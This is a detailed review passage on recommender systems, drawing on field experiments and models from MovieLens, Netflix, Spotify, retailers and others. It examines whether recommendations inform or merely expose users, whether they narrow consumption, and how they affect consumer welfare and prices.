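The team added random noise to the rankings so that the top picks varied between visits. It measured the user's beliefs about two of the eight recommended films in the survey just before recommending them and again in the next survey. For comparison, both surveys also included two exposure-only films with similar predicted ratings.

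The team invited 4,572 recently active users who had each rated between 100 and 3,000 films. Of these, 1,452 enrolled, and the main analysis covers the 1,006 who completed at least one survey and stayed for at least a week. They were committed film watchers who already knew the site, so the results may not apply to new users choosing from their first few recommendations.

Participants were supposed to complete an average of 20 surveys each but completed only about four. The experiment was registered on 14 May, more than six weeks after it began, but with most of the study period still ahead.

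### How much more users watched

MovieLens doesn't show films, so the team had to infer what people watched. One measure counted any film a user rated during the experiment. A stricter one also used survey answers about whether and when the user had watched it.

In the preferred analysis, which uses the stricter measure, users watched 1.2% of the control films. Exposure added 0.2 percentage points and recommendation added 1.8, for a total of 3.2%. The paper's introduction gives the 1.8 points as the difference from the control films, but in the regression results they are added to the exposure effect.

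The estimates vary with the measure and with the films in the comparison:

| Films compared | Measure of watching | Control | Added by exposure | Further added by recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 750 | Any rating | 0.7% | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| All 750 | Stricter | 0.7% | 0.1 points | 0.8 points |
| Films shown in the experiment and their matches | Any rating | 1.2% | 1.1 points | 1.3 points |
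| Films shown in the experiment and their matches | Stricter | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 1.8 points |

In the third row, exposure has nearly as large an effect as recommendation. But the survey asked users to rate any film they had already seen, so many of those extra ratings are probably for films they watched years ago. The stricter measure is meant to exclude these, which makes the small exposure effect in the last row more believable.

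Another comparison uses only films in the survey that users said they had not seen. Users later watched, by the stricter measure, 1.5% of the films the site did not recommend and about 2.7% of those it did. This difference of 1.2 points is probably a safer estimate than 1.8, because every film in the comparison had already had some exposure.

The results for all 750 films also give a reason to prefer the smaller figure. An extra 0.8% of 250 films is two films per user. A typical user would have seen about 32 top picks, eight after each of four surveys, so each pick would have had to raise the chance of watching that film by about 6 percentage points. Perhaps users rated some top picks that they had watched long before, or found films from the recommended set elsewhere on the site.

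Even the 1.2 points reflect exposure as well as information. A top pick stayed on the homepage, one click from its trailer, until the user completed another survey, so it got more exposure than a film that appeared only in the survey. A cleaner test would have put some films in the same row without a predicted rating or the "top picks" label.

The effect is also small in absolute terms, at about one extra viewing for every 80 films recommended. MovieLens users have to find the film on another service. On Netflix, where viewers only have to press play, the effect could be much larger, and more of it could come from exposure.

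### Do users choose what they believe they will like?

If information matters, users' beliefs should predict what they watch. Among exposure-only films, users were about 1 percentage point more likely to watch a film for each extra star in their expected rating. For the same expected rating, they were 2 to 3 percentage points less likely to watch it when they were least sure of that rating than when they were completely sure.

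The second result is what we would expect from users with a positive γ, who mark down uncertain items. The takeaway customers and book readers described earlier seemed drawn to uncertainty instead. Aridor and colleagues say in their plan that they would expect the second result only if users are fairly myopic, since someone who wanted to explore might choose a film because she was unsure about it.

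However, the team did not randomise beliefs. A user who already intends to watch a film may read about it and become surer about it. People also tend to be surer about famous films, which are often easier to find. The result is therefore only moderate evidence of caution.

Recommendations raised viewing most for films that users were already sure about. This result is more awkward for the information account, under which recommendations should have the most influence on users who are unsure. For a film with an expected rating of 3.5 stars, the estimates imply that a recommendation raises the chance of watching by nearly 3 percentage points if the user is completely sure and by less than half a percentage point if she is least sure.

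The estimates of effect size are imprecise, but recommendations had a larger effect when users were already sure about a film than when they were unsure, and the difference is statistically significant. This looks more like the effect of a reminder than of new information, since someone who is confident that she will enjoy a film doesn't need more information about it. The uncertain films may have been too unattractive for a little information to make a difference, but that doesn't explain why recommendations had such a large effect when users were already sure.

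A comparison of more and less experienced users gives better support for the information account. In *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations*, a revised version of the study, Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) conclude that information influences choices more than exposure does, particularly among less experienced consumers. The December 2024 revision has the same conclusion. People with less experience presumably know less about the films on offer, so they have more to learn from a recommendation. If the sample is unchanged, though, even the less experienced users had rated more than 100 films. The effect sizes given here are from the 2022 version.

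### How far beliefs moved

The repeated surveys allow a more direct test, because they show whether users changed their minds about a film after the site recommended it. Aridor and colleagues found no detectable change, on average, in users' uncertainty or in the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction.

The effect of a recommendation depended on how uncertain users were at first. Among the least sure users, uncertainty fell by about 0.017 more for recommended films than for similar films that the site did not recommend, on a scale from 0 (completely sure) to 1 (least sure). This difference is about 7% of one step (0.25) on the five-point survey question. These users' expected ratings also moved about 0.055 stars closer to the site's prediction.

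These changes are too small to explain much of the extra viewing. If an extra star adds about 1 point to the chance of watching a film, 0.055 stars adds about 0.05 points, even if the whole change is upwards. The fall in uncertainty adds about the same amount. Together they account for less than a tenth of the 1.2-point increase, even for the users whose beliefs moved most.

But the test is biased against finding an effect. A user who found a recommendation convincing may have watched the film before the next survey, so the team couldn't record a second belief. If a recommendation persuades one in 80 people, the repeated survey answers will mostly come from those it didn't persuade. The small average changes are therefore compatible with the information account but only weakly support it.

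The reported beliefs are also imprecise. Users earned nothing for accurate answers, and someone rating ten posters before reaching the homepage may not think hard about each one. The team argues that users had no reason to lie because better answers would help the site serve them. This seems right, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, which would make small changes harder to detect.

Trust may matter too. MovieLens is non-commercial and has nothing to gain from recommending one film over another, so users can trust its predictions. Users of a service that also produces films might reasonably discount its advice.

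### Looking films up

Recommendations had a clearer effect on whether users looked for more information. Users later opened the details page for 1.2% of the films in the surveys that were not recommended, and recommendation raised that rate by 4.5 percentage points. Exposure alone had no detectable effect.

Convenience must explain some of this difference, because a top pick had a link to its details page and a film in the survey did not. But making information easier to reach is one way a recommender can inform people, so a recommendation can change a user's beliefs even if she ignores the predicted rating.

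Users who opened a film's page between two surveys were surer about the film afterwards, by 0.055 on the scale from 0 to 1, and their expected ratings were about 0.19 stars closer to the site's prediction. Both changes are larger than those that followed a recommendation alone. But the users chose which films to look up, so the page may not have caused all of the change. For example, a user who had just heard about a film from a friend might open its page and become surer because of both the friend and the page.

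Visits to films' details pages could explain more of the extra viewing than the shifts in beliefs do. Recommendation led to about four extra visits for every extra viewing, so the visits could account for all the extra viewing if a quarter of them ended with the user watching the film. The published results do not show whether the extra visits and the extra viewings involved the same films.

### What users learn about similar films

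Aridor and colleagues tested whether users who learn about one film also learn about similar ones. They measured how similar films were using scores for 1,128 tags, and checked how sure users were about films they had not seen.

Users were surer about films that were close to one they had already watched. Two films from the same franchise are on average 0.115 units closer together than other pairs. When a film was a tenth of that amount farther from the nearest film a user had seen, the user was less sure about it by about a seventh of a step on the survey scale. This estimate controls for differences between users and between films, so the pattern isn't simply due to everyone being surer about famous films.

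The result fits the model, but it is only an association. Someone who has watched many westerns may also read about westerns and have friends who recommend them, and any of the three could make her surer about the next one. The plan included a more direct test of the learning rule, which was whether uncertainty falls after a user watches a similar film. The main analysis in the 2022 paper instead compares films using each user's first reported beliefs about them. It also covers only how sure users were, so it does not show whether a good film raised their expectations of similar films and a bad one lowered them. The camera study described earlier is better evidence for that part of the model.

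Recommendations alone had no detectable spillover, as users were no surer about films close to a top pick than about films farther away. The margin of error rules out an effect even a quarter as large as the one for the nearest film users had watched, so a small sample can't fully explain the result. But the comparison is somewhat unfair, because users had seen only a few rows of recommended posters but had watched films for years.

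In the model, a change in a user's beliefs about one film has a smaller effect on her beliefs about similar films. Recommendations hardly changed users' beliefs even about the recommended films, so any spillover to similar films would have been too small for the experiment to detect.

A recommendation broadens a user's experience mainly if she follows it. If she watches a recommended musical, she finds out how much she likes it and can judge similar musicals better, but if she ignores it, she probably knows no more about musicals than before. On MovieLens, users watched fewer than 3% of the top picks that had appeared in the survey, so they learned very little about their own tastes from most recommendations.

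Users were surer about films similar to those they had seen, and recommendations worked best on films they were sure about. These results suggest that many of the extra viewings prompted by recommendations were of films similar to ones users already knew, although the team did not test this directly.

Following a single recommendation can also affect later choices, because a user who enjoys her first musical may choose others. This could help her discover a new taste. But Aridor and colleagues point out that a platform could use recommendations to steer people towards the kinds of products it supplies or earns the most from.

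## Whether recommender systems narrow consumption in practice

Nguyen, Hui and colleagues (2014), in *Exploring the filter bubble*, followed MovieLens users over time and found that the films the site recommended to them became slightly more alike. The films that users rated also became more alike, but less so for users who took recommendations than for users who did not. Aridor and colleagues designed their 2020 model to explain this surprising result.

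To compare films, the team used tag scores like those in the MovieLens experiment described earlier. The scores reflect content, so two obscure westerns can count as similar even if nobody has watched both. GroupLens describes the other steps in a post about the study. The team dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had suggested those films to learn the user's tastes. It also dropped the next three months of ratings, when users might still have been entering films they had watched before joining. It divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten. The team put users who took recommendations in at least half of their blocks in one group and users who never took any in another, and compared how varied each group's films were at the beginning and end of their histories.

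Users chose whether to follow recommendations, so the comparison is not randomised. Someone who is curious about unfamiliar films might follow more recommendations and would also have watched a wider range of films without them. If the groups began with different levels of variety, some of the later difference could be regression to the mean. The study is therefore good evidence that people's viewing narrows even when they don't follow recommendations, but weak evidence that recommendations slow the narrowing.

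Observational data from Spotify suggest the opposite. Anderson and colleagues (2020), as summarised by Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020) in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, found that self-directed listening was more varied than algorithm-driven listening. Users whose listening became more varied over time did so by moving away from the algorithms. Self-selection could explain this result as easily as the MovieLens one, so answering the question requires experiments.

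### Three measures of diversity

Researchers measure the variety within each user's consumption, the overlap between users, and how far total sales or views concentrate on a few items. A recommender can raise some of these measures while lowering others, as an example with three users shows.

| | Before recommendations | After recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | Western 1, Western 2 | Western 1, Musical 1 |
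| Ben | Musical 1, Musical 2 | Western 1, Musical 1 |
| Cara | Thriller 1, Thriller 2 | Western 1, Musical 1 |

Each user now watches two genres instead of one, so each user's viewing is more varied. But six films used to have one viewer each, and now two have three viewers each and four have none. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) calls this combination the diversity paradox. If the same users moved from the right-hand column to the left, each would watch fewer genres, while total viewing would spread across more films.

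Researchers commonly use two indices to measure concentration in the total. The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* is the sum of the squared shares of all items, which equals the chance that two randomly drawn viewings are of the same film. In the example, it rises from 0.17 to 0.5. The *Gini coefficient* is 0 when all items sell equally and close to 1 when a few items account for nearly all sales. It rises from 0 to 0.67 in the same example.

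Overlap can also change without much change in the total. If all fans of westerns settled on the same ten westerns and all fans of musicals on the same ten musicals, users with similar tastes would overlap far more, but a western fan and a musical fan would still have no films in common.

Reviews do not always distinguish between these outcomes. *Filter Bubbles in Recommender Systems* (Areeb, Nadeem and colleagues, 2023) concludes that there is evidence of filter bubbles, but its definition of the term could cover any of the three outcomes.

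### Concentration of total sales and views

Whether recommendations concentrate total consumption seems to depend on what they replace. At Netflix, a newer recommender spread viewing more widely than an older one. From February to April 2025, in an experiment with 8,559,252 subscribers, the company froze the recommendation system for one group and kept updating it for the other. Aridor and colleagues found that over the 60 days, concentration, as measured by the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, was 5.7% lower for recommended titles and 1.2% lower for played titles under the updated system. If two random plays had a 1% chance of being of the same title under the frozen system, the chance would be 0.988% under the updated one.

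The most popular 5% of titles lost share, mostly to moderately popular ones. The least popular half of the catalogue gained almost nothing. These changes were small, but they came from about two months of routine engineering, and none of the updates targeted titles by popularity. Both groups had recommendations throughout, so the experiment does not show what people would watch without them.

The furniture retailer Wayfair showed personalised recommendations to 95% of customers and recommendations based on popularity to the other 5%. According to *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024), total searches and sales were more diverse with personalisation.

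Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, found the opposite in a two-week experiment on the Canadian website of a large retailer in August 2013. The experiment covered 1,138,238 users and 82,290 products. About 876,000 users were in a control group that saw no recommendation panel. Another 125,000 saw products that people who viewed the same item had also viewed, and 137,000 saw products that people who bought the same item had also bought.

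Both kinds of recommendation made views and purchases more concentrated, and the kind based on purchases had the larger effect. Recommendations increased sales of niche products, but they increased sales of popular products more, so niche products lost market share. For example, if a popular product's sales rise from 100 to 120 and a niche product's from 10 to 11, the niche product's share of their combined sales falls from 9.1% to 8.4%.

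These results are compatible. Shoppers who see no panel have to search and browse for themselves, which may spread their purchases more widely than a simple recommender does. A list of popular items presumably concentrates purchases even more than a simple recommender, so personalisation can appear to concentrate purchases when compared with no panel but spread them when compared with a popularity list.

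The effect of recommendations also depends on the software. Better software needs less data to match titles with viewers, which may be why moderately popular titles gained at Netflix and the least popular ones did not. The retail experiment is the best evidence comparing recommendations with no recommendations, but the retailer used an older method, so the results may not apply to current systems. The results are also based on few purchases, because only about 1.5% of users bought anything.

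### Variety within each user's consumption

The evidence on individual users is less consistent. Netflix subscribers with the updated system played 1.2% more distinct titles, while their total plays rose by only 0.62%. This only hints at greater variety, because someone who watches a third crime drama has played another title without trying a new kind of title.

Sun, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Content Diversity and User Exploration in Online Movie Recommenders*, tried to broaden what MovieLens users watched. They first interviewed active users. Of the 16 who discussed narrowness, 12 had at some point found the recommendations too narrow, although most of those who expressed an attitude towards this were neutral.

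The team then sorted films into 24 clusters by their tags and ran a six-week experiment with 1,859 users in late 2022. Some users kept the usual homepage, some got an extra row of broad recommendations, and some got the extra row and a slider to set how varied the list was. At the broadest setting, each page held one film from every cluster.

Among users whose past ratings were less varied than the median, those who had been given the slider opened more film pages in the three months after the experiment, 2.4 per session against 1.7 in the control group. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the team made dozens of comparisons and this one only just reached statistical significance. Recommending a broader range of films did not detectably change the range that people rated, even in this group.

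An experiment at Spotify by Holtz and colleagues found that personalised recommendations narrowed the range of podcasts each user streamed. It covered 852,937 paying users in 17 countries who had never streamed a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, their home pages all showed a row of ten podcasts to try. For one group, a neural network chose the podcasts based on each user's music listening and demographic details. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their own age group, gender and country.

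Personalisation raised the number of podcasts streamed by 28.9%. The measure of variety was *Shannon entropy*, which is zero when all of a user's streams are in one category and rises as they spread more evenly over more categories. Among people who streamed anything, entropy was 11.5% lower with personalisation. For streams that started on the home page, it was 17.7% lower, roughly equivalent to going from 1.9 equally used categories to 1.7.

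Personalisation also changed who streamed podcasts, so that comparison is not fully causal. Newcomers who tried a single podcast could lower the average even if no one else's habits had changed. The team therefore estimated the effect separately for people who would have streamed a podcast with or without personalisation, and found that it narrowed their listening too.

Another weakness of the measure is that nearly a third of podcasts had more than one category label, so a user could score above zero after streaming only one. The users whom personalisation brought to podcasts streamed only about 1.5 on average. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that some of the apparent narrowing may therefore reflect podcasts with fewer labels. The row also disappeared once a user had streamed or followed a podcast, so the experiment shows how a first recommendation affects early listening, not the effect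 of years of recommendations.

Holtz and colleagues also cite an experiment by Claussen, Peukert and Sen (2019) on a news site, in which personalisation reduced the variety of what each reader consumed, even in parts of the site that were not personalised.

At the Canadian retailer, by contrast, recommendations hardly affected variety within users. Lee and Hosanagar describe the differences as statistically insignificant, although their chart shows one of them, for purchases, as significant. The size of the differences matters more than their significance. Lee and Hosanagar computed each buyer's Gini coefficient over all categories, and because the average buyer bought only two or three items, everyone scored near 0.998. If the categories were the 963 detailed subcategories that they used elsewhere, the groups differed by about a twentieth of a subcategory per buyer. Two weeks of shopping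 is probably too little to show whether a person's habits are narrowing.

### Differences between users

Personalisation made Spotify users less alike. The index of how far their mix of categories differed from the average rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753. The baseline again affects the result, because listeners who receive the same ten popular podcasts as others of their age, gender and country are likely to resemble one another.

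In the retail experiment, by contrast, Lee and Hosanagar examined which products people bought together and found that recommendations helped individual customers explore but led similar customers to the same kinds of products. This explains how total sales could become more concentrated without individual customers buying a narrower range, as in the three-user example.

### How a recommender can narrow choices by learning from them

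In the 2020 model, narrowing comes from the user, who learns about some items and not others. A recommender can cause narrowing in a similar way, because it learns from what people choose, and people choose largely from what it shows them. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that recommending a title to the average Netflix user triples the chance that she watches it.

Suppose Ana likes westerns and musicals equally, but three of the first four films she watches on a new service happen to be westerns. The system infers that she prefers westerns and fills three quarters of her page with them. If she picks from the page at random, about three quarters of her viewing will be westerns, which seems to confirm the inference. A system that showed only the genre with the best record would show her only westerns and get no more data about whether she likes musicals. Her viewing can narrow in these ways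 even if her tastes and her beliefs about films stay the same.

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates the *algorithmic feedback loop* with 100 users who each choose one item per round while new items keep arriving. On average, these users know 98% of an item's value to them in advance, so they have almost nothing to learn. But the order of the list strongly affects their choices. An item in tenth place has to look about six times as good as the item in first place before a user will choose it.

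The researchers compared a recommender trained once, after 50 rounds, with one retrained every round on all the choices so far. With a single training, users' choices became slightly more alike, then returned to the level of overlap that perfect recommendations would produce. With repeated training, similar users' choices overlapped more than they would under perfect recommendations, and the excess grew as the rounds went on, without a matching gain in the value users got. This happened with popularity rankings, content-based filtering, matrix factorisation and recommendations based on friends' choices.

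Users who lost the most value also tended to have the most excess overlap with their nearest neighbour. In a preliminary test, Chaney and colleagues reweighted the training data to account for the influence of earlier recommendations. This reduced the overlap and increased value, so the feedback loop may be partly avoidable.

Chaney and colleagues measured overlap between users and inequality between items, but not the variety of each user's choices. Their simulation is therefore better evidence for homogenisation than for narrowing, although they write that the loop leads users to a narrower range of items. The size of the effect depends on how strongly users favour the top of the list.

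*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) provides field evidence of such a loop from a Chinese short-video service with more than 400 million daily users. For about a week in spring 2022, the service gave a small ranking boost to videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep. The boost applied only between 1 and 5 a.m. and ended for each user after they received one of the videos. In a sample of 200,000 users, 18.5% of the boosted group received one, compared with 2.3% of the control group.

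The boosted group's late-night use rose by 14.75% instead of falling, and was still 3.6% higher eight weeks later. Over those eight weeks, the share of the group's recommended videos about games was 3.9% higher than in the control group, and the share about books was 2.4% lower. Categories that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the system had shown some people too little celebrity content to learn how much they liked it, and that the campaign supplied the missing data. The estimated effects are large enough to warrant some caution, because they would mean that a single reminder nearly doubled late-night use among the people who received one because of the boost. But the lasting changes in the feed are hard to explain unless the system learned from how users responded.

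This loop did not clearly narrow anyone's consumption. The Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a measure of concentration, rises by less than 0.1% when calculated from the average category shares that Luo and colleagues report. An average can hide narrowing or broadening in individual feeds, and here new data seem to have filled a gap in what the system showed.

### Telling the two causes apart

A user's own learning and the system's feedback loop can both make her choices more alike over time. Each can also reinforce the other, because the system trains on her narrow choices. Several observations would help to tell the two effects apart.

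Narrowing among people who get no recommendations cannot come from the loop. The book experiment by Gong and colleagues described earlier is the clearest case, because participants chose increasingly similar synopses without any recommender. The MovieLens users who ignored recommendations also narrowed their choices, although they may have come across recommended films while browsing. Users' own learning therefore seems to cause some of the narrowing, but it is unclear how much the loop adds.

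A user who learns from a bad western should expect less from similar films and watch fewer of them, but a system that counts every play as a sign of interest will show her more westerns whether or not she enjoyed the first one. If people keep watching more of a genre that they rate poorly, the feedback loop is a more likely cause than their own learning. This test would not work on a system that also learns from ratings or from whether people finish what they start.

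Evidence on what users do where the recommender has no influence would also help. A user's beliefs still affect her choices when she searches for a title or opens another service, whereas the loop acts mainly through what the system shows. At Spotify, variety was 17.7% lower for streams from the home page but only 3.3% lower for streams from elsewhere in the app, so most of the narrowing occurred on the page with the recommendations. But Spotify did not update the recommendations during the experiment, so this narrowing came from what the page displayed and not from repeated training.

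Another test is to show users a more varied page. If the loop keeps their choices narrow, those choices should broaden soon after the change, but if users expect little from unfamiliar films, they will pass them over. In the MovieLens experiment with broad recommendations, the films people rated did not become more varied, which fits the second explanation. The experiment is not a strong test, because users could ignore the new row and had to go elsewhere to watch anything.

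The most direct experiment would randomly assign users to a system that keeps learning from their choices or one that stops learning, keep the software and catalogue otherwise the same, and track the variety of each user's viewing for months. Netflix came close when it froze its system for one group, but the other group also got better software, so the results combine the effects of continued learning and better software.

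Researchers running such an experiment should also ask users what they expect from films they have not tried, as in the MovieLens surveys. If Ana expects to enjoy musicals but watches none because her page no longer shows them, the loop is probably responsible. If her page shows musicals and she skips them because she expects to dislike them, her own beliefs are narrowing what she watches.

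## What narrow experience costs consumers

If Ana skips all musicals because she expects to dislike them, she loses out only if she would have enjoyed some of them more than the films she watched instead. Aridor and colleagues measure such losses by comparing users' realised welfare, the average value they got from what they consumed.

This average differs from a risk-averse user's own utility. The model gives her a utility of 1 − e^(−γx) from an item worth x, so a bad film hurts her more than an equally good one pleases her. Two films worth 0 and 2 have an average value of 1, and two films worth 0.8 each have an average of 0.8. If γ = 1, her average utility is 0.43 from the first pair and 0.55 from the second, so she prefers the second pair even though its realised welfare is lower. The measure therefore counts as a loss some of the value that a cautious user willingly gives up for safety.

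### Welfare and similarity

Under the oracle, realised welfare does not depend on the similarity correlation ρ. A higher ρ puts a user's best items closer together but hardly changes how good they are. Without recommendations, realised welfare rises with ρ, because the user learns more from each item she tries about others she might like.

Recommendations increase welfare, but by less as ρ rises, because welfare with recommendations stays flat while users without them do better by learning from experience. Aridor and colleagues write the opposite in one sentence, apparently by mistake, since the gain shrinks in both their stated finding and their explanation.

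When ρ = 0, trying one item teaches users nothing about the others, and the model's formulas give the averages directly. The table is for 20 choices from 200 items, where starting expectations and true values both have a standard deviation of 1 (σ̄ = σ = 1).

| β | No recommendation | Recommendation | Oracle | Share of the gap that recommendations close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 | 2.47 | 0% |
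| 0.4 | 1.75 | 1.88 | 2.57 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.75 | 2.47 | 3.02 | 57% |
| 2 | 1.75 | 3.90 | 4.28 | 85% |

In the model, users lose welfare because they lack information, and narrow consumption is an unreliable sign of that loss. At ρ = 0, users consume an equally diverse set of items in all three regimes, so nobody's consumption is too narrow, but users without recommendations fall furthest short of the oracle. As ρ rises, their consumption narrows and their welfare improves.

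### Does a more varied diet mean a better one?

Aridor and colleagues also compared users within each regime, to see whether those with more varied consumption did better. The correlation between diversity and realised welfare depended on the regime and on risk aversion:

| | No risk aversion (γ = 0) | High risk aversion (γ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | Negative | None |
| Recommendation | None | Positive |
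| Oracle | None | None |

The negative correlation arises because disappointment makes risk-neutral users try films further away. Suppose Ana and Ben both expect zero from every film, with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.5. Ana's first film is worth 1, so she tries its neighbour, which is worth 0.5 on average. Ben's first film is worth −1, so he tries a film on the far side of the circle, which is worth about zero on average. Over the two films, Ana averages 0.75 and Ben −0.5. Ben's viewing is more varied only because he was unlucky, and Ana would have averaged 0.5 if she had moved as far as he did.

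Very cautious users may keep choosing films similar to one they have seen whether or not they liked it, so this choice no longer shows that they are happy with such films. Without recommendations, diversity and welfare were almost uncorrelated overall, and welfare was highest among cautious users with moderate diversity.

Recommendations make it easier for cautious users to leave a poor area, because knowing the common values removes some of their uncertainty. For example, suppose γ = 5, σ = 1, β = 1 and ρ = 0.5, and a user has tried one film. Without recommendations, she marks down a distant film by 1.25 points more than a neighbour of the film she tried. The difference falls to 0.63 points with recommendations. This probably explains the positive correlation, since users who move often move to a better area.

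Aridor and colleagues' formal finding of no correlation under the oracle makes more sense than the possible positive relation they mention in their discussion, because γ cannot affect the choices of someone who faces no uncertainty.

Diversity is therefore a poor measure of welfare. A user may have a varied history because she has found several things she loves or because she keeps being disappointed. Adding random films would raise diversity but usually lower welfare. The field results on variety have the same limitation. Personalisation at Spotify increased podcast listening and made it less varied, but neither change shows how much people enjoyed what they heard.

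### The gain over what she would have watched anyway

Aridor and colleagues propose judging a recommendation by how much it improves on the user's own choice:

gain = value of what she consumes with the recommendation − value of what she would have consumed without it

Their *John Wick* example shows how this differs from judging a system by its accuracy. Suppose a user has just enjoyed *John Wick* and will watch two more films this week. She is risk-neutral, the system can recommend one film, and she accepts its prediction for that film as her own expectation. For simplicity, watching one film doesn't change what she expects from the others.

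| Film | Value she expects | Value the system predicts | Standard deviation of the prediction error | Expected total from two films if recommended | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *John Wick: Chapter Two* | 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Another action film | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 0 |
| A heist comedy | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| A musical | −1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0 |

Without a recommendation, she watches the sequel and the other action film. The sequel has the highest predicted value and the most accurate prediction, but recommending it has no effect because she would watch it anyway. If the system recommends the comedy, she watches it instead of the other action film and gains 0.7 points on average. There is about a 26% chance that the comedy turns out worse than the film it replaces, so a good recommendation by this criterion will quite often disappoint. A user with γ above about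 1.7 would decline the comedy because of its uncertainty, so recommending it would not benefit her.

*Online Search and Optimal Product Rankings* derives a related rule for online shops. To increase consumer surplus, the value buyers get beyond what they pay, a shop should promote "diamonds in the rough", products that are much better than shoppers expect. But in the film example, the musical isn't good enough to replace either film she had planned to watch, even though it exceeds her expectation by 1.5 points and the comedy by only 1.2.

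The main difficulty is predicting what a user would have done without the recommendation, which a platform usually can't observe. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, therefore use simulated travellers. One of their rules recommends an outing only if it is likely enough to be worth the trip. Another makes a recommendation only if the traveller's expected regret is small, and otherwise lets her choose.

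Uğurel and Yabe describe regret as a comparison with what the traveller would have chosen on her own, but their formula compares the recommendation with the best available activity. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, she might have chosen an outing worth 1 point, while the system suggests one worth 2 and the best is worth 3. The suggestion is 1 point better than her own choice, but the formula gives it a regret of 1 point. A system that had to keep regret below 1 point would withhold the suggestion, even though it would have helped her.

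### How much poor information costs

Reimers, Riedl and Waldfogel (2025), in *The welfare cost of imperfect consumer information*, estimate how much people lose by not knowing which video games they will like. They used data on 100 of the most popular paid games on Steam, an online games shop, and on 50,000 users who had each bought at least 20 of those games. The data include how long people played each game they owned. Shops selling other products rarely have such information about what happens after a purchase.

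The researchers measured the value of a game by how many hours a person would play it. For games a user did not own, they predicted the hours using matrix factorisation and added a random error similar in size to its prediction errors for games people owned. They then worked out which games each user would have bought if she had known these hours in advance. In their utility function, people value both playing time and the other things they could buy with their money.

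| | Hours played | Spending | Change in consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual purchases | 2,166 | $508 | |
| Full information about games already bought | about 1,870 | $169 | +$245 |
| Full information about all 100 games | about 3,500 | about $220 | +$626 |

In the second row, users skip the purchases that turned out badly and keep about 12 of their 34 games. This accounts for 39% of the total gain. The rest comes from games they would have played a lot but never bought. The total gain of $626 is more than these users originally spent on their games.

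Consumers could recover part of the loss by following the best predictions from the same data, which would raise surplus by $292. Reimers and colleagues put this at 38.8% of the full gain, although the dollar averages give 47%, perhaps because they averaged the percentages differently. Much of the benefit would not require personalisation. By their percentages, knowing only each game's average playing time would recover about 31% of the full gain, compared with about 24% for a personalised system with only 10 hidden factors.

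More experienced users had less to gain from full information. The gain was about 1.5 times spending for people who joined Steam in 2015 or 2016, compared with less than 1.2 times for those who joined by 2011. This fits the idea that experience can partly replace recommendations, but people who joined early may also differ in other ways.

The biggest weakness is the assumption that every hour of play is equally valuable, so a brilliant game that takes ten hours counts for much less than a dull one played for a hundred. Reimers and colleagues tested this assumption in two ways. First, they found that users who left both positive and negative reviews were more likely to give bad reviews to games they played little for the money. Second, they let the value of an hour differ between games as much as the sales data would allow. Full information then increased effective playing time by 60% for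 the same spending, compared with 94% in the main analysis. The loss is therefore probably large, but the dollar amount is uncertain. The researchers also assumed that users paid average prices, although many people buy games in sales, and held prices fixed even though spending would fall by more than half.

The study measures the total loss from poor information. Missed genres account for only part of that loss, so the study doesn't show how much consumers lose from narrow experience alone. Someone can waste money on disappointing games even while trying ten genres, and a person who plays only strategy games may have chosen well.

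### What personalised rankings gain for shoppers

*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* (Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, 2024) reports a large randomised experiment at an online retailer. Some shoppers saw products in an order chosen for them, and others all saw the same list of bestsellers. Those with personalised rankings searched more and bought more.

Consumers who buy more do not necessarily buy better products, and a retailer may push profitable ones. *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings* therefore fits a model of how people search and uses it to infer the objective of the retailer's algorithm. It concludes that the algorithm gave some weight to profit, but that personalisation still increased consumer surplus substantially. Uğurel and Yabe note that the gains were unevenly distributed.

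An experiment at the furniture retailer Wayfair provides evidence on how satisfied buyers were. *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) compared personalised and bestseller rankings for 9 million shoppers from January 2020 to December 2021. Shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought and 2.3% more likely to buy again in the same category. Returns are better evidence of a poor match than clicks are, because returning furniture takes effort. But the two groups may have bought different kinds of products, and people return some kinds less often than others.

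Korganbekova and Zuber also estimated how much shoppers would lose if the system had less data about them. Clearing browsing histories after seven days of inactivity, as the Safari browser may do, would reduce consumer welfare from $25 to $20. In their largest estimate, browser restrictions would reduce it to $18. These figures come from simulated shoppers. They don't measure the whole value of personalisation, because the system would still personalise with the data it had.

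These experiments compare personalised rankings with bestseller lists, so the benefits come from both better information and greater exposure. The gains in Bohren and colleagues' quiz experiment came from information alone.

### When sellers raise their prices

Better matches can also make people pay more. Kaye (2025) studied this in *The Personalization Paradox* using data on Expedia hotel searches, including an experiment that listed hotels in random order. He trained four recommenders, each with more personal data than the last, and simulated how hotels would adjust their prices to the new rankings and how travellers would then revise what they expected from the rankings.

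With prices fixed, personalisation increased consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue, or about $0.9 billion when scaled to all of Expedia's 2013 bookings. But when hotels could change their prices, the most personalised system reduced consumer surplus by 5% of booking revenue, or about $2 billion. Hotel profits rose by 4.9%, and travellers lost almost twice as much as hotels gained.

When the platform shows a hotel mainly to people it suits, the hotel can raise its price without losing many of them. Everyone then pays the same higher price, rather than a price based on what each person can afford. *Personalization, Consumer Search, and Algorithmic Pricing* finds that personalised rankings may also lead automated pricing systems to charge more, because cutting a price does less to improve a product's position in the ranking.

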